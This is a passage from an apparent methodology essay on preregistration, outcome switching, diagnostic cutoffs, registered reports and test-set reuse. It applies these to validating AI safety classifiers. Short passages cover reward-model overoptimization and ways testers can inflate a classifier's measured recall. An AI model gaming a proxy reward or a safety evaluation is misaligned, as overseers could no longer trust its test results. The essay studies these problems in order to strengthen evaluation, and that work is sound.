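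Two details in the tables count against registration as the main cause. First, Kaplan and Irvin classed a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, which could be years after the trial began. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Some of those entries may still have preceded the results, but a trial that had run for years would normally already have had a written protocol with a primary outcome. Second, five of the earlier trials showed significantly fewer deaths from any cause, compared with at most one of the later trials. Death from any cause is hard to redefine, so outcome switching cannot easily explain the drop in such findings, although the numbers are small and Kaplan and Irvin's test found no significant difference.

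Evidence from other trials is also ambiguous. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of very large trials, 33 of 120 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, so a low success rate is normal at that scale. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* examined 35 fertility trials in four leading journals. Three of five trials from 2010–2015 had no significant result, compared with nine of 12 from 2021–2025. This rise came years after the editors' rule took effect, and the share of trials with at least 700 participants rose from 20% to 83% between the same periods. These counts are too small to establish a trend, but they show that the kinds of trials being published can change along with the results.

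A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Kaplan and Irvin's sample has no registered trials before 2000 and no unregistered ones afterwards, so statistical adjustment cannot solve this problem. A stronger design would compare similar registered and unregistered trials from the same years, preferably with registration assigned at random. Kaplan and Irvin say that their data do not allow a causal conclusion. Their result is consistent with either a large or a small effect of registration.

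### Registered outcomes and published outcomes

Researchers can look for outcome switching more directly by comparing a trial's registered outcomes with its published ones. Before public registries existed, this required access to unpublished documents. *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004), for example, used the protocols of trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995.

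Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, used registry entries instead. They examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology, published in high-impact journals and indexed in 2008. Only 147 (45.5%) were adequately registered, meaning a clear primary outcome was entered before the trial ended. Another 89 had no registration, and the rest were registered too late or too vaguely. Among the 147, the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 46 (31%).

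Mathieu and colleagues could assess the effect of the change in 23 of those 46 trials, and in 19 of the 23 it favored a statistically significant result. If each change were equally likely to favor or disfavor significance, 19 or more of the 23 would favor it about once in 770 times. Honest corrections need not divide evenly, and the other 23 trials may have been different, but the pattern is hard to explain unless some researchers made the change to get a significant result.

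Other studies found that changes favored significant results less often. Goldacre and colleagues summarize the review by Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, which covered 27 such comparisons. The median share of trials with a changed primary outcome was again 31%. Eight of the 27 examined the direction of the changes, which favored significant results in half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often could not see every outcome that a trial had measured.

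The share of trials with changed primary outcomes has stayed similar. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found changes in 130 of 389 trials that had registered clear outcomes in advance (33%). *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, which covers journals on digestive and liver disease, found them in 76 of 285 (27%). *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 articles covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimated the share at between 29% and 37% and found no evidence that it depended on the year of the article. But many of the pooled articles did not report whether the authors had disclosed the change or whether the registration came before the trial.

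In the 389 trials, the most common change was omitting a registered primary outcome or no longer labeling it as primary. In the digestive and liver journals, the most common change was measuring the outcome at a different time. Vague entries are also a problem because nobody can tell whether the researchers followed them. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 55 of 413 trials (13%) had registered a primary outcome too vaguely to compare with the published one.

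Evidence on whether stricter rules reduce outcome switching is limited. *Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture* found inconsistent primary outcomes in 13 of 38 trials (34%) in journals that required registration, compared with 19 of 33 (58%) in journals that did not. Journals that require registration may attract more careful researchers, so the rule may not have caused the difference. Unregistered outcomes are also not always misleading. *Does information from ClinicalTrials.gov increase transparency and reduce bias?* describes a review of omega-3 studies in which 25 outcomes first appeared in the publications. The results for specific outcomes were similar whether or not researchers had registered them.

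### How journals handled the discrepancies

Goldacre and colleagues tried to get discrepancies corrected as they appeared. They read all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. The five journals were publicly listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline for reporting trials. CONSORT allows researchers to change an outcome after the trial starts if the article declares the change and gives the reasons.

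For each trial, a team member took the outcomes from a protocol written before the trial began or, if none was public, from the registry. The team searched the article for each outcome. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior academic repeated it. The team counted openly declared changes as correct reporting and did not judge motives.

The articles correctly reported 74 of 97 primary outcomes (76%) and 450 of 818 secondary outcomes (55%). They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy. The 87% includes discrepancies in secondary outcomes, so it is not comparable with the 31% in the earlier studies. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a planned primary outcome altogether.

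The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials:

| Journal | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print its letters. Of the five journals, only the *BMJ* formally corrected a trial's outcomes, and it did so for one trial.

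Some of the editors' objections had merit. The *Annals* editors wrote that planned outcomes can turn out to be "suboptimal or wrong" and that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". They also called registry entries vague and outdated, and preferred to rely on protocols. Goldacre and colleagues answered that CONSORT permits changes if they are disclosed, and that none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial started. But registry entries can be unreliable. For one trial, the team found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol.

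Other replies treated the check as someone else's responsibility. *JAMA* said inaccurate entries were more a matter for the people who oversee the registries. The *New England Journal* said any interested reader could compare the documents, a task that had taken Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial. Both journals said they lacked space for every planned outcome, though their articles included undeclared new ones. The *New England Journal* also said it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT.

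The *New England Journal* gave journalists a list of six alleged errors in Goldacre and colleagues' assessment of one trial. The team rejected all six. It said that in one case the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment. The team was judging its own dispute, but it published its coding sheets and acknowledged two errors among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded.

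Researchers have since tried checking for discrepancies before publication. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* mentions a trial that sent registration details to peer reviewers, with no measurable benefit. Assigning one reviewer to compare the registration with the manuscript may work better. *Discrepancy review* (2022) tried this on 21 manuscripts at two journals, and the authors acted on most of the comments. It was a feasibility study, so it cannot show how many discrepancies would have remained after ordinary review.

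Registries let outsiders find outcomes that had changed since registration, but finding them took hours of skilled work, and journals seldom acted on the discrepancies. A registered plan for validating a safety classifier would need somebody with the time to compare it with the final report and the authority to delay deployment if the two differ.

### Cutoffs in diagnostic tests

The closest medical equivalent of validating a classifier is a diagnostic accuracy study. Researchers give the test to a group of people, use a more trusted method (the reference standard) to establish who has the disease, and report the test's sensitivity and specificity. If the test produces a score, they also need a cutoff, which they often choose using the study's own data.

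In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (2008), Leeflang, Moons and colleagues simulated studies of tests with known accuracy and picked each cutoff by the same rule as Levis and colleagues. When a test's true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, the estimates were about 90% in studies of 40 people and 86% in studies of 200. The shape of the distribution of test scores made little difference.

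Leeflang and colleagues also tried three statistical remedies, such as assuming a particular distribution for the scores or smoothing the curve that relates sensitivity to specificity. More robust methods reduced the bias, but less so when their assumptions were wrong. Fixing the cutoff beforehand avoids this bias without such assumptions. Levis and colleagues later confirmed this by resampling real patients' records.

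This evidence supports a causal conclusion better than the heart trials do. The researchers knew the right answer and changed only how they chose the cutoff, so nothing else can explain the inflation. But the evidence covers only this one choice and does not show whether people follow their plans.

Small samples and flexible cutoffs are common. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires. The median study had 194 participants, about 20 of them with depression. About three-quarters of the studies found a "best" cutoff that differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those, the researchers recommended their own cutoff for the population they had studied. Levis and colleagues found similar variation by chance when they resampled from a single population, though researchers often attribute such differences to the characteristics of their patients.

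Selective reporting of cutoffs can even produce impossible results. Raising the cutoff on a questionnaire means that fewer people test positive, so sensitivity can only fall or stay the same. Yet *The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2 (PHQ-2)* describes a 2012 meta-analysis in which estimated sensitivity rose with the cutoff. The studies had tended to publish results only for cutoffs that performed well, so each cutoff's average came from a different set of studies, mostly ones in which that cutoff had done well.

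Few researchers register diagnostic accuracy studies. The EQUATOR Network's *28. Registration*, guidance for the STARD reporting checklist, cites an evaluation of 351 accuracy studies published in high-impact journals in 2012, of which 15% were registered. According to *Infrequent and incomplete registration of test accuracy studies*, only 16 studies, or 5% of the sample, had registered their published primary outcome before the study was complete. Korevaar, Hooft and colleagues (2017), in *Facilitating prospective registration of diagnostic accuracy studies*, still described registration as rare.

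Checklists have helped a little. The journal *Radiology* made the STARD checklist mandatory in 2016. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* found a registration number in one of 39 of the journal's accuracy studies from 2015 and in five of 27 from 2019. Fewer than a third of the 2019 studies reported a prespecified cutoff for the reference standard, the equivalent of the rule annotators use to decide that a prompt is harmful. In *European Radiology*, *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* found that one of 114 accuracy studies mentioned registration. So few studies are registered that researchers have little basis for testing whether registration makes published accuracy more reliable.

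### A proxy that improved while patients died

All of this concerns whether researchers report the outcome they chose. A trial in the late 1980s showed how important it is to choose the right one. Heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats have a higher risk of sudden death. Certain drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors had reason to think the drugs would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients with few or no symptoms. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave patients one or more of three drugs to see whether any would suppress the extra beats. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%) had responded. Only those patients were then randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo for the main comparison, so the treatment had already succeeded on the proxy in everyone being compared.

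After an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* gives a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators continued with the third drug, moricizine, in a second trial. They stopped that one early too, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: first CAST ... then CAST-II*, because the rate of cardiac deaths was excessive in the first two weeks of treatment and a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

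Kaplan and Irvin list CAST's primary outcome as cardiac death or cardiac arrest, and CAST was one of only two of their 55 trials to show significant harm on the primary outcome. If the investigators had instead chosen suppression of extra heartbeats, the drugs would have passed, even though they more than doubled the death rate. CAST ran before public registries existed, but registering that other outcome and following the registration perfectly would not have prevented the mistake.

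For a safety classifier, recall on labeled prompts is a surrogate measure, like the extra heartbeats. The registered primary outcome should measure the target constraint as directly as possible. For example, experts could try to get serious help with weapons from the complete system, with the classifier running, while other experts judge what they got. Recall would then be a secondary outcome.

CAST is an even closer parallel for reward models. The investigators chose each patient's drug by whether it suppressed extra heartbeats, the proxy, much as training favors answers that score well with the reward model. Extra beats predicted death in untreated patients, but they were not guaranteed to remain a good predictor once doctors selected drugs to suppress them. Overoptimization of a reward model is the same kind of failure, so the primary outcome should be the behavior of the trained model,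 judged by people or tests that played no part in the training.

Measuring the target directly is expensive. CAST needed 1,455 patients taking one of two drugs or a placebo, and expert attempts to misuse a chatbot cost far more than benchmark prompts. But to validate a proxy, developers only need to measure the target constraint on a sample of conversations.

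## Registered reports in psychology and economics: comparisons and critics

Medical journals mostly learned of switched outcomes after they had published the trial, when correcting it was awkward. Psychologists have tried moving outside review to the start of a study, through registered reports. Economists usually just file their plans, and their main registry accepts plans with very little detail.

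### Review before the results

When a researcher only files a plan in a registry, nobody has to read it. The reviewers of a registered report read the plan while the researchers can still change it. They may object that the sample is too small or that an outcome has no clear definition, and the researchers revise the plan until the editor accepts or rejects it. After acceptance, the researchers can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with the editor's approval, but they can still add exploratory analyses to the final article. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and over 300 journals have adopted it.

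Reviewers also compare the finished article with the plan. This makes deviations easy to see, as *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* points out, whereas they may go unnoticed with an ordinary preregistration.

Early acceptance also changes researchers' incentives. Someone who has only preregistered a plan still needs a result that a journal will publish, while the author of an accepted registered report gets a publication whatever the result. This incentive does not transfer well to safety classifiers. A developer cannot promise to deploy a classifier whatever the test shows, because the test is meant to keep bad classifiers from being deployed. The developer could promise to publish the result, or hire an outside tester whose fee doesn't depend on it, but a failed test would still delay the product.

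The reviewers' questions transfer more easily. PCI Registered Reports, which reviews plans independently of any journal, asks whether a study includes enough quality checks, such as positive controls, to show that the test worked. In the running example, the tester could add 20 blatant requests for weapons instructions that any working classifier would flag. If the classifier missed several of them, the tester would suspect a fault in the test software and discount the whole run, regardless of the recall it measured. The service also accepts plans for blinded analysis, in which analysts make decisions without seeing how they affect the result. Annotators could settle disputed labels without knowing which prompts the classifier had missed, which would prevent the bias from rechecking only the misses.

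Review before the results takes time, typically several months, and researchers on short contracts often cannot wait that long.

### Fewer positive results

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the article's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

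The 96% success rate is too high to come from unbiased reporting. Psychologists often aim for a sample large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so even if every hypothesis were true, only about 80% of such studies would find support. Haeffel (2022) likewise argues in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* that either nearly all of psychology's theories are correct or its literature is biased, and that failed replications point to bias.

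It is harder to say how much of the 52-point gap comes from the format. Suppose researchers tested equally promising hypotheses in both formats, so that 44 of every 100 ordinary studies would give a positive result if analyzed without bias and 56 would not. For 96% of published results to be positive, about 54 of those 56 studies would have to stay unpublished. If all 100 were published, researchers would have to turn 52 of the 56 into positives through flexible analysis. Both could have happened to some degree, but bias on that scale would be extraordinary, so the hypotheses probably differed as well.

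A researcher who expects a negative result has more to gain from a registered report's guarantee of publication, which also makes it safer to test an unlikely hypothesis. Researchers who choose the format may be unusually careful in all their work. Many early registered reports, including all those in the collection that *Registered Reports* introduced, repeated older experiments, and psychologists often choose to repeat findings they doubt. Scheel and colleagues therefore called the reduction of bias "a plausible factor" in the difference.

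The comparison also cannot separate two effects of registered reports. The format prevents journals from rejecting papers because their results are negative, and it prevents authors from adjusting an analysis until the result is positive. The first effect could in principle explain the whole gap, but only the second is relevant to motivated tuning of a classifier's validation.

In the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), Soderberg and colleagues asked whether registered reports are also better studies. They had 353 researchers review 29 registered reports and 57 comparison articles, with the format partly concealed. Each reviewer read one registered report and one matched article, in random order. Reviewers rated eight qualities after reading only the introduction and methods, seven more after the results,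 and four at the end.

Registered reports scored higher on average than the comparison articles on all 19 ratings. The differences were large for the rigor of the methods, the rigor of the analysis and overall quality, but the difference for novelty was small enough that it could be due to chance. Half of the comparison articles had the same lead authors as the registered reports, so careful authors alone are unlikely to explain the result. Authors might still save the registered format for their best projects, and the Center's Tim Errington, one of the study's lead authors, said the causal inference is less certain without random assignment. The Center also promotes registered reports, so an independent replication would be useful.

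The higher ratings for methods are the most relevant finding for safety testing, because the reviewers gave them before seeing any results. Review at this stage could catch a design fault, such as measuring accuracy on a test set that is 98% harmless. Timestamping a plan without review would leave the fault in place.

Better evidence may come from experiments. In the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*, each participating journal runs a randomized trial of a related policy. Under this policy, when reviewers ask for new data, the editor judges the authors' plan for collecting them before anyone knows the results. For registered reports themselves, *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of studies in psychology, still found only limited evidence.

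### Registration with and without a detailed plan

Economists register field experiments with the American Economic Association, whose form requires only an outline. Researchers can attach a pre-analysis plan that details the hypotheses, outcome variables and statistical models. About half do not, and nobody at the registry vets the plans.

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, used this variation to separate the effect of preregistering a study from the effect of writing a pre-analysis plan. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, and 44 of those had a pre-analysis plan.

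Brodeur and colleagues looked for two kinds of distortion. One is p-hacking, adjusting or selecting analyses until a result becomes statistically significant. Economists usually call a result significant when the estimated effect is at least 1.96 times its standard error. If researchers push results over that threshold, too many will fall just above it and too few just below. Brodeur and colleagues counted the results on each side, between 1.46 and 2.46. The share above 1.96 was only two percentage points smaller for registered trials than for unregistered ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.449).

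The other distortion is publication bias. The team estimated how many times more likely a significant result was to be published than a nonsignificant one:

| Trials | Relative chance of publication for a significant result |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| All preregistered | 1.65 |
| Preregistered without an analysis plan | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with an analysis plan | 1.38 |

Registration alone made no visible difference, but registered trials with a plan did better than those without one. The share of their results just above the 1.96 significance threshold was also about ten percentage points lower. At the looser 10% threshold, the plans made no difference.

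This evidence for detailed plans is weaker than it first appears. Trials with a plan did not have significantly fewer results just above the significance threshold than unregistered trials. Part of the contrast between registered trials with and without a plan arises because those without one looked worse than unregistered trials. Registration is unlikely to have caused that, and different kinds of researchers or projects probably ended up in each group. Brodeur and colleagues also call their analysis of plans exploratory, because they added it at the suggestion of seminar audiences. They warn that plans might help less if journals made them compulsory, because some authors would write them only to satisfy the rule.

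The registrations were loose. About a third of the results in registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention, and eight of the 83 articles reported no registered outcome at all. Some registrations listed only "health outcomes" rather than a specific measure such as "incidence of cardiac arrest". Brodeur and colleagues found no clear evidence that specific wording alone reduced p-hacking. The argument for it is mainly logical, since any analysis of health data would fit a plan to study "health outcomes". Similarly, a developer who registers "we will measure the classifier's recall" can still choose the annotators, categories and threshold later.

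Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, compared psychologists' plans written on a detailed form, which someone then checked for completeness, with plans written on a form that gave little guidance. The detailed form left researchers fewer open choices, but it still left some.

Researchers do not always follow even detailed plans. Claesen and colleagues checked the studies that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Only two of the 27 studies followed their plans throughout, and the researchers disclosed every deviation in only one of the others. Van den Akker and colleagues compared 459 psychology preregistrations with the resulting articles. More than half of the studies omitted a registered hypothesis, and more than half added a new one. Van den Akker and colleagues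 did not find enough evidence to conclude that the added hypotheses were more often significant than the others, so these changes may reflect carelessness or ordinary rethinking more than a search for significant results. In medicine, some of the studies that tested for such a bias found that changes to outcomes clearly favored significant results.

### A retracted paper on rigor

In 2023, Protzko and colleagues published an article in *Nature Human Behaviour* that was later retracted over their claims to have preregistered it. The group included leading advocates of preregistration, among them Brian Nosek, director of the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, a co-author of *False-Positive Psychology*. Four laboratories had spent years discovering new effects, testing them with large samples and repeating one another's experiments. The Center's *The reforms are working* announced the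 results for 16 new discoveries. When other laboratories repeated the experiments, the effects were on average 97% as large as in the original laboratory's confirmatory test, compared with about 50% in earlier replication projects. Protzko and colleagues credited the high rate to rigorous practices, including preregistration.

The blog post *Of course it's preregistered just give me a sec* (2023) quotes the article's statement that "All confirmatory tests, replications and analyses were preregistered". Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer checked the project's public files and found that this was not true. According to their *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, the researchers had planned to test whether merely studying an effect makes it shrink. The data did not support this "decline effect", and the researchers moved most of those results to a supplement. The published article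 was instead about replicability, a change that would count as switching the primary outcome in a clinical trial. The researchers had not registered the ways they measured and analyzed replicability.

The journal retracted the article in September 2024 after investigating for more than seven months. The retraction notice cites, among other problems, "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" (quoted in Jessica, 2024, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*). Jessica, one of the reviewers whom the journal consulted, looked for the preregistrations that the article claimed existed for its pilot studies and found only a handful. Two reviewers of the original manuscript had already complained that it gave too little detail about the pilots.

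*Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* (Hill, 2024) quotes the authors as saying "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors". Under Jessica's post, a commenter who writes as one of the critics rejected that description, arguing that the article had obscured the study's original purpose. The public files show what changed, but not whether the authors misled themselves or their readers. Another commenter observed that many published papers have similar faults and are never retracted. The retraction removed the claim that this project had demonstrated why the 16 effects replicated, but it does not show that the effects were false.

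Without the dated files, nobody could have proved that the main question had changed. But the journal accepted the article's statement about preregistration without an effective check, and outsiders found the error only after publication, by spending unpaid hours reading the files. A developer who writes "preregistered" on a safety report would get the same undeserved credit if nobody read the plan before deployment.

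### What critics say registration cannot do

Some critics think the emphasis on registration is misplaced even when researchers follow their plans. Szollosi and colleagues argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the theory and what is measured, and that registering the test does not strengthen a weak link. Bell and Kampman (2021) describe in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* the wider complaint that many psychological theories can explain findings but make no concrete predictions that an experiment could refute. A researcher can register a prediction that follows only loosely from such a theory and honestly confirm it, but still learn little from the result.

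Defenders mostly accept this and reply that registration has the narrower purpose of stopping people from presenting a selected result as a planned one. Validating a classifier does not test a broad theory, but it does assume that recall on labeled prompts predicts whether the deployed system will refuse to give serious help with weapons. A plan should state that assumption so that reviewers can question it, because registering the recall test does not make the assumption true.

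Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) make a more technical objection in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*. They dispute the common beliefs that analysts must never use the same data twice and that exploratory research is statistically poor. On their account, an inference is valid if the calculation correctly reflects how the analyst arrived at it, regardless of when the analyst chose the analysis.

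The earlier example of a tester who saw one miss in 59 prompts and then added 34 more shows why these critics have a point. A classifier whose true recall is exactly 95% passes that procedure 7.5% of the time, whether or not the tester registered it beforehand, so a tester who describes the procedure accurately can still report the correct error rate.

That calculation assumes that the tester would have given up after a second miss. If the tester would have continued to 124 prompts, the next size at which the simple rule allows a pass, the same classifier would pass 9.3% of the time. In both cases the report would read "one miss in 93 prompts". To work out the error rate, a reader needs to know what the tester would have done with different data, and a tester who did not preregister may not remember or may prefer not to say.

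*The torture of straw men*, a reply to Devezer and colleagues, argues that statistics can justify distinguishing a pattern predicted in advance from one found by searching the data. It makes this case both in the traditional framework, which is based on error rates, and in the Bayesian one, which updates the probability of a hypothesis. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Multiple analyses can be valid if the calculation accounts for the whole search, and a registered plan is one way to establish what the search included.

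Lakens (2024) grants that we could simply trust scientists who do not mention any flexible analysis. But if science should not rest on trust, he argues, other researchers must be able to judge for themselves how severely a claim was tested. To do that, they need to know which choices were still open when the results came in, and registration gives them evidence of this. The argument is stronger for a company that tests its own classifier, because outsiders have more reason to doubt its account than that of an academic with no product to sell.

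Bell and Kampman note that a registered analysis is only one of many reasonable ones, and recommend a multiverse analysis, which runs them all. This would be a useful addition to registration, because a classifier that passes 120 of the 128 possible analyses in the running example is a safer choice than one that passes only the registered analysis. The plan should still list the choices in advance, since a tester who makes them afterwards can pick lenient ones.

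The argument over exploration matters less for safety testing, because developers can explore freely on data they do not use for the final check. Exploration may well reveal a kind of attack that nobody thought to register, and developers should act on that discovery immediately.

### When a deviation makes a test better

Following a plan strictly can mislead. FORRT, a group that publishes guidance on open research, says that departing from a plan is not wrong in principle, provided researchers list and discuss each change and show how it affected the results. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* adds severity as a criterion, which can be quantified using the running example.

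Suppose a registered plan requires a classifier to catch 95% of 400 harmful prompts, and the tester then learns that 40 of them were in the classifier's training data, so it will catch all 40. A classifier that catches only 93% of new harmful prompts would now pass the registered test about 17% of the time. If the tester removes the 40 prompts and requires 95% recall on the other 360, the same classifier would pass about 8% of the time. Deviating from the plan would be better in this case because it roughly halves the chance of accepting a classifier that should fail.

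Suppose the tester instead drops up to five misses whose labels seem doubtful. If five such misses are always available, the classifier with 93% recall passes about 25% of the time, compared with 6.6% under the plan. The test becomes much easier to pass, even if each of those labels really is doubtful.

The two changes differ in whether they depend on the classifier's results. The tester can identify leaked prompts by searching the training data, without knowing which prompts the classifier caught, and would remove the same 40 whether the classifier was passing or failing. But the tester found the five doubtful labels by looking at the classifier's misses. To make the second change fairly, annotators would recheck all 400 labels, or a random sample, without seeing the classifier's answers.

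Some good deviations make a pass more likely. If a software fault truncated 30 prompts before they reached the classifier, misses on those prompts do not measure its recall. The tester should rerun all 30 with the fault repaired and, as a safeguard, include those the classifier caught and report the results with and without the repair. Other deviations require a narrower claim. If the cyber-abuse labels prove unusable, the tester can still report recall for weapons and self-harm, but the developer has no evidence that the classifier works on cyber abuse and should not deploy it as though it did.

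Testers can't easily judge their own deviations from the plan, because a reason that suits them will seem better than it is. In registered reports, an editor decides whether to allow a deviation. A developer could give that decision to someone outside the product team who knows the plan and the proposed change but has not seen the scores. The same person could compare the final report with the plan line by line before deployment. This is easier when the plan states each choice as a number or a named procedure, because the reviewer doesn't have to guess what the tester meant.

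## Machine learning: test-set reuse and a trial of preregistration

Machine-learning researchers have long reused test data against textbook rules. Teams adjust their models to beat published scores on a public benchmark, and they report results on the same test examples for years. Several teams have checked whether this practice leads to adaptive overfitting, and most found little, although in theory it could be severe enough that many of the published gains would disappear on new data.

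### New test sets for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. They drew images from the original sources, followed the original labeling instructions, and ended up with 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then ran a wide range of existing models on the old and new test sets.

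Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models stayed in almost the same order. Adaptive overfitting should hurt the newest models most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning against the old test set. In fact the models with the highest old scores, which were generally the newer ones, lost the least. On CIFAR-10 the relationship was roughly

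new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

so two models that scored 93% and 96% on the old test would score about 84.5% and 89.5% on the new one. The gap between them grows from three points to five.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Chance could explain only a point or so of the drop. To see how much image selection mattered, they made three versions of the new ImageNet test from one pool of candidate images. The versions differed in how often annotators had agreed that an image showed the object in its label. Average accuracy was 12 points lower than on the original test for one version and 2 points higher for another, though the team had checked the labels in all three. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a statistical bias in how the team had matched new images to old ones.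 After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop on ImageNet remained unexplained.

The new tests do not rule out one kind of overfitting. Recht and colleagues point out that years of tuning could have raised every model's score by about the same amount, which would not change the rankings.

### Contests with a hidden second test

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of harder images by using contests on the website Kaggle. Kaggle usually splits a contest's test set at random into two parts. Participants see their score on the public part after every submission, and the private part decides the winner when the contest ends. Because both parts come from the same data, a model that does much better on the public part has probably overfitted to it, unless the parts are so small that luck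 explains the gap.

The team examined 120 contests. In most of the 34 that used plain accuracy as the metric, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points, and either score was about equally likely to be higher. Five contests had larger gaps. One had a split that was not truly random, and the other four had very little test data: a public set of 90 examples, private sets of 100 and 209, and a set of brain recordings from only seven people.

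There was some overfitting. Among the top tenth of submissions in one popular contest, public scores were about a point better than private ones, and a stricter statistical test found more gaps than chance would produce. Individual teams can also do worse than the average suggests. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its model semi-automatically to raise its public score. That team finished first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the final one. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) expresses more concern about overfitting than Roelofs and colleagues do, but part of its evidence comes from showing the contests with the largest gaps, which is weak evidence of how common such gaps are.

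### What protected these benchmarks

Most of the test sets were large. Of the 34 Kaggle contests, the one with the most submissions had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples, so chance gave each score a standard deviation of at most 0.1 points. By Russo and Zou's formula, the best score among 35,247 submissions fixed in advance would overstate that submission's accuracy by less than half a point on average. With the running example's 400 harmful prompts, the limit on this average overstatement is 5.8 points for the same number of submissions. Submissions that build on earlier scores can exceed these limits, but a larger test set also reduces the noise they can fit. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

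Some well-known AI tests are far smaller. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest. By 2024, its organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

Kaggle's participants also had few choices to exploit. The contest's host picks the test data and the metric before anyone enters, and Kaggle runs the private test itself, so participants can't relabel difficult images or switch to an averaging method that raises their score. Such a contest already has most of what a preregistration would add, and an outside party holds the data. The good record of these contests is therefore weak evidence about a developer who controls the labels, metric and threshold.

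Rankings are also easier to protect from inflated scores than pass/fail decisions are. If tuning adds 1.5 points to every model's score, a researcher can still tell which method works better, because the order stays the same. But a safety classifier with a true recall of 94% would appear to meet a 95% requirement.

### Language models and AI agents

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this inflation directly. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training a model. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, three of which test language understanding, using eight model designs for each benchmark. They did 30 runs per design and tried 30 random combinations of settings in each run. They then picked the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score,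 and compared the test scores of the two.

Tuning on the test set raised CIFAR-10 scores by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on average. The increase was 1.3 to 2.8 points on a language benchmark with 2,767 examples in total, which tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. When the team tuned every model on the test set, the rankings stayed the same except for two swaps between neighbors. But 18 of the 40 models would have moved up at least one place if each had been the only one tuned that way. A developer who compares a new classifier tuned on the test set with an older one that was not gives the new one the same unfair advantage.

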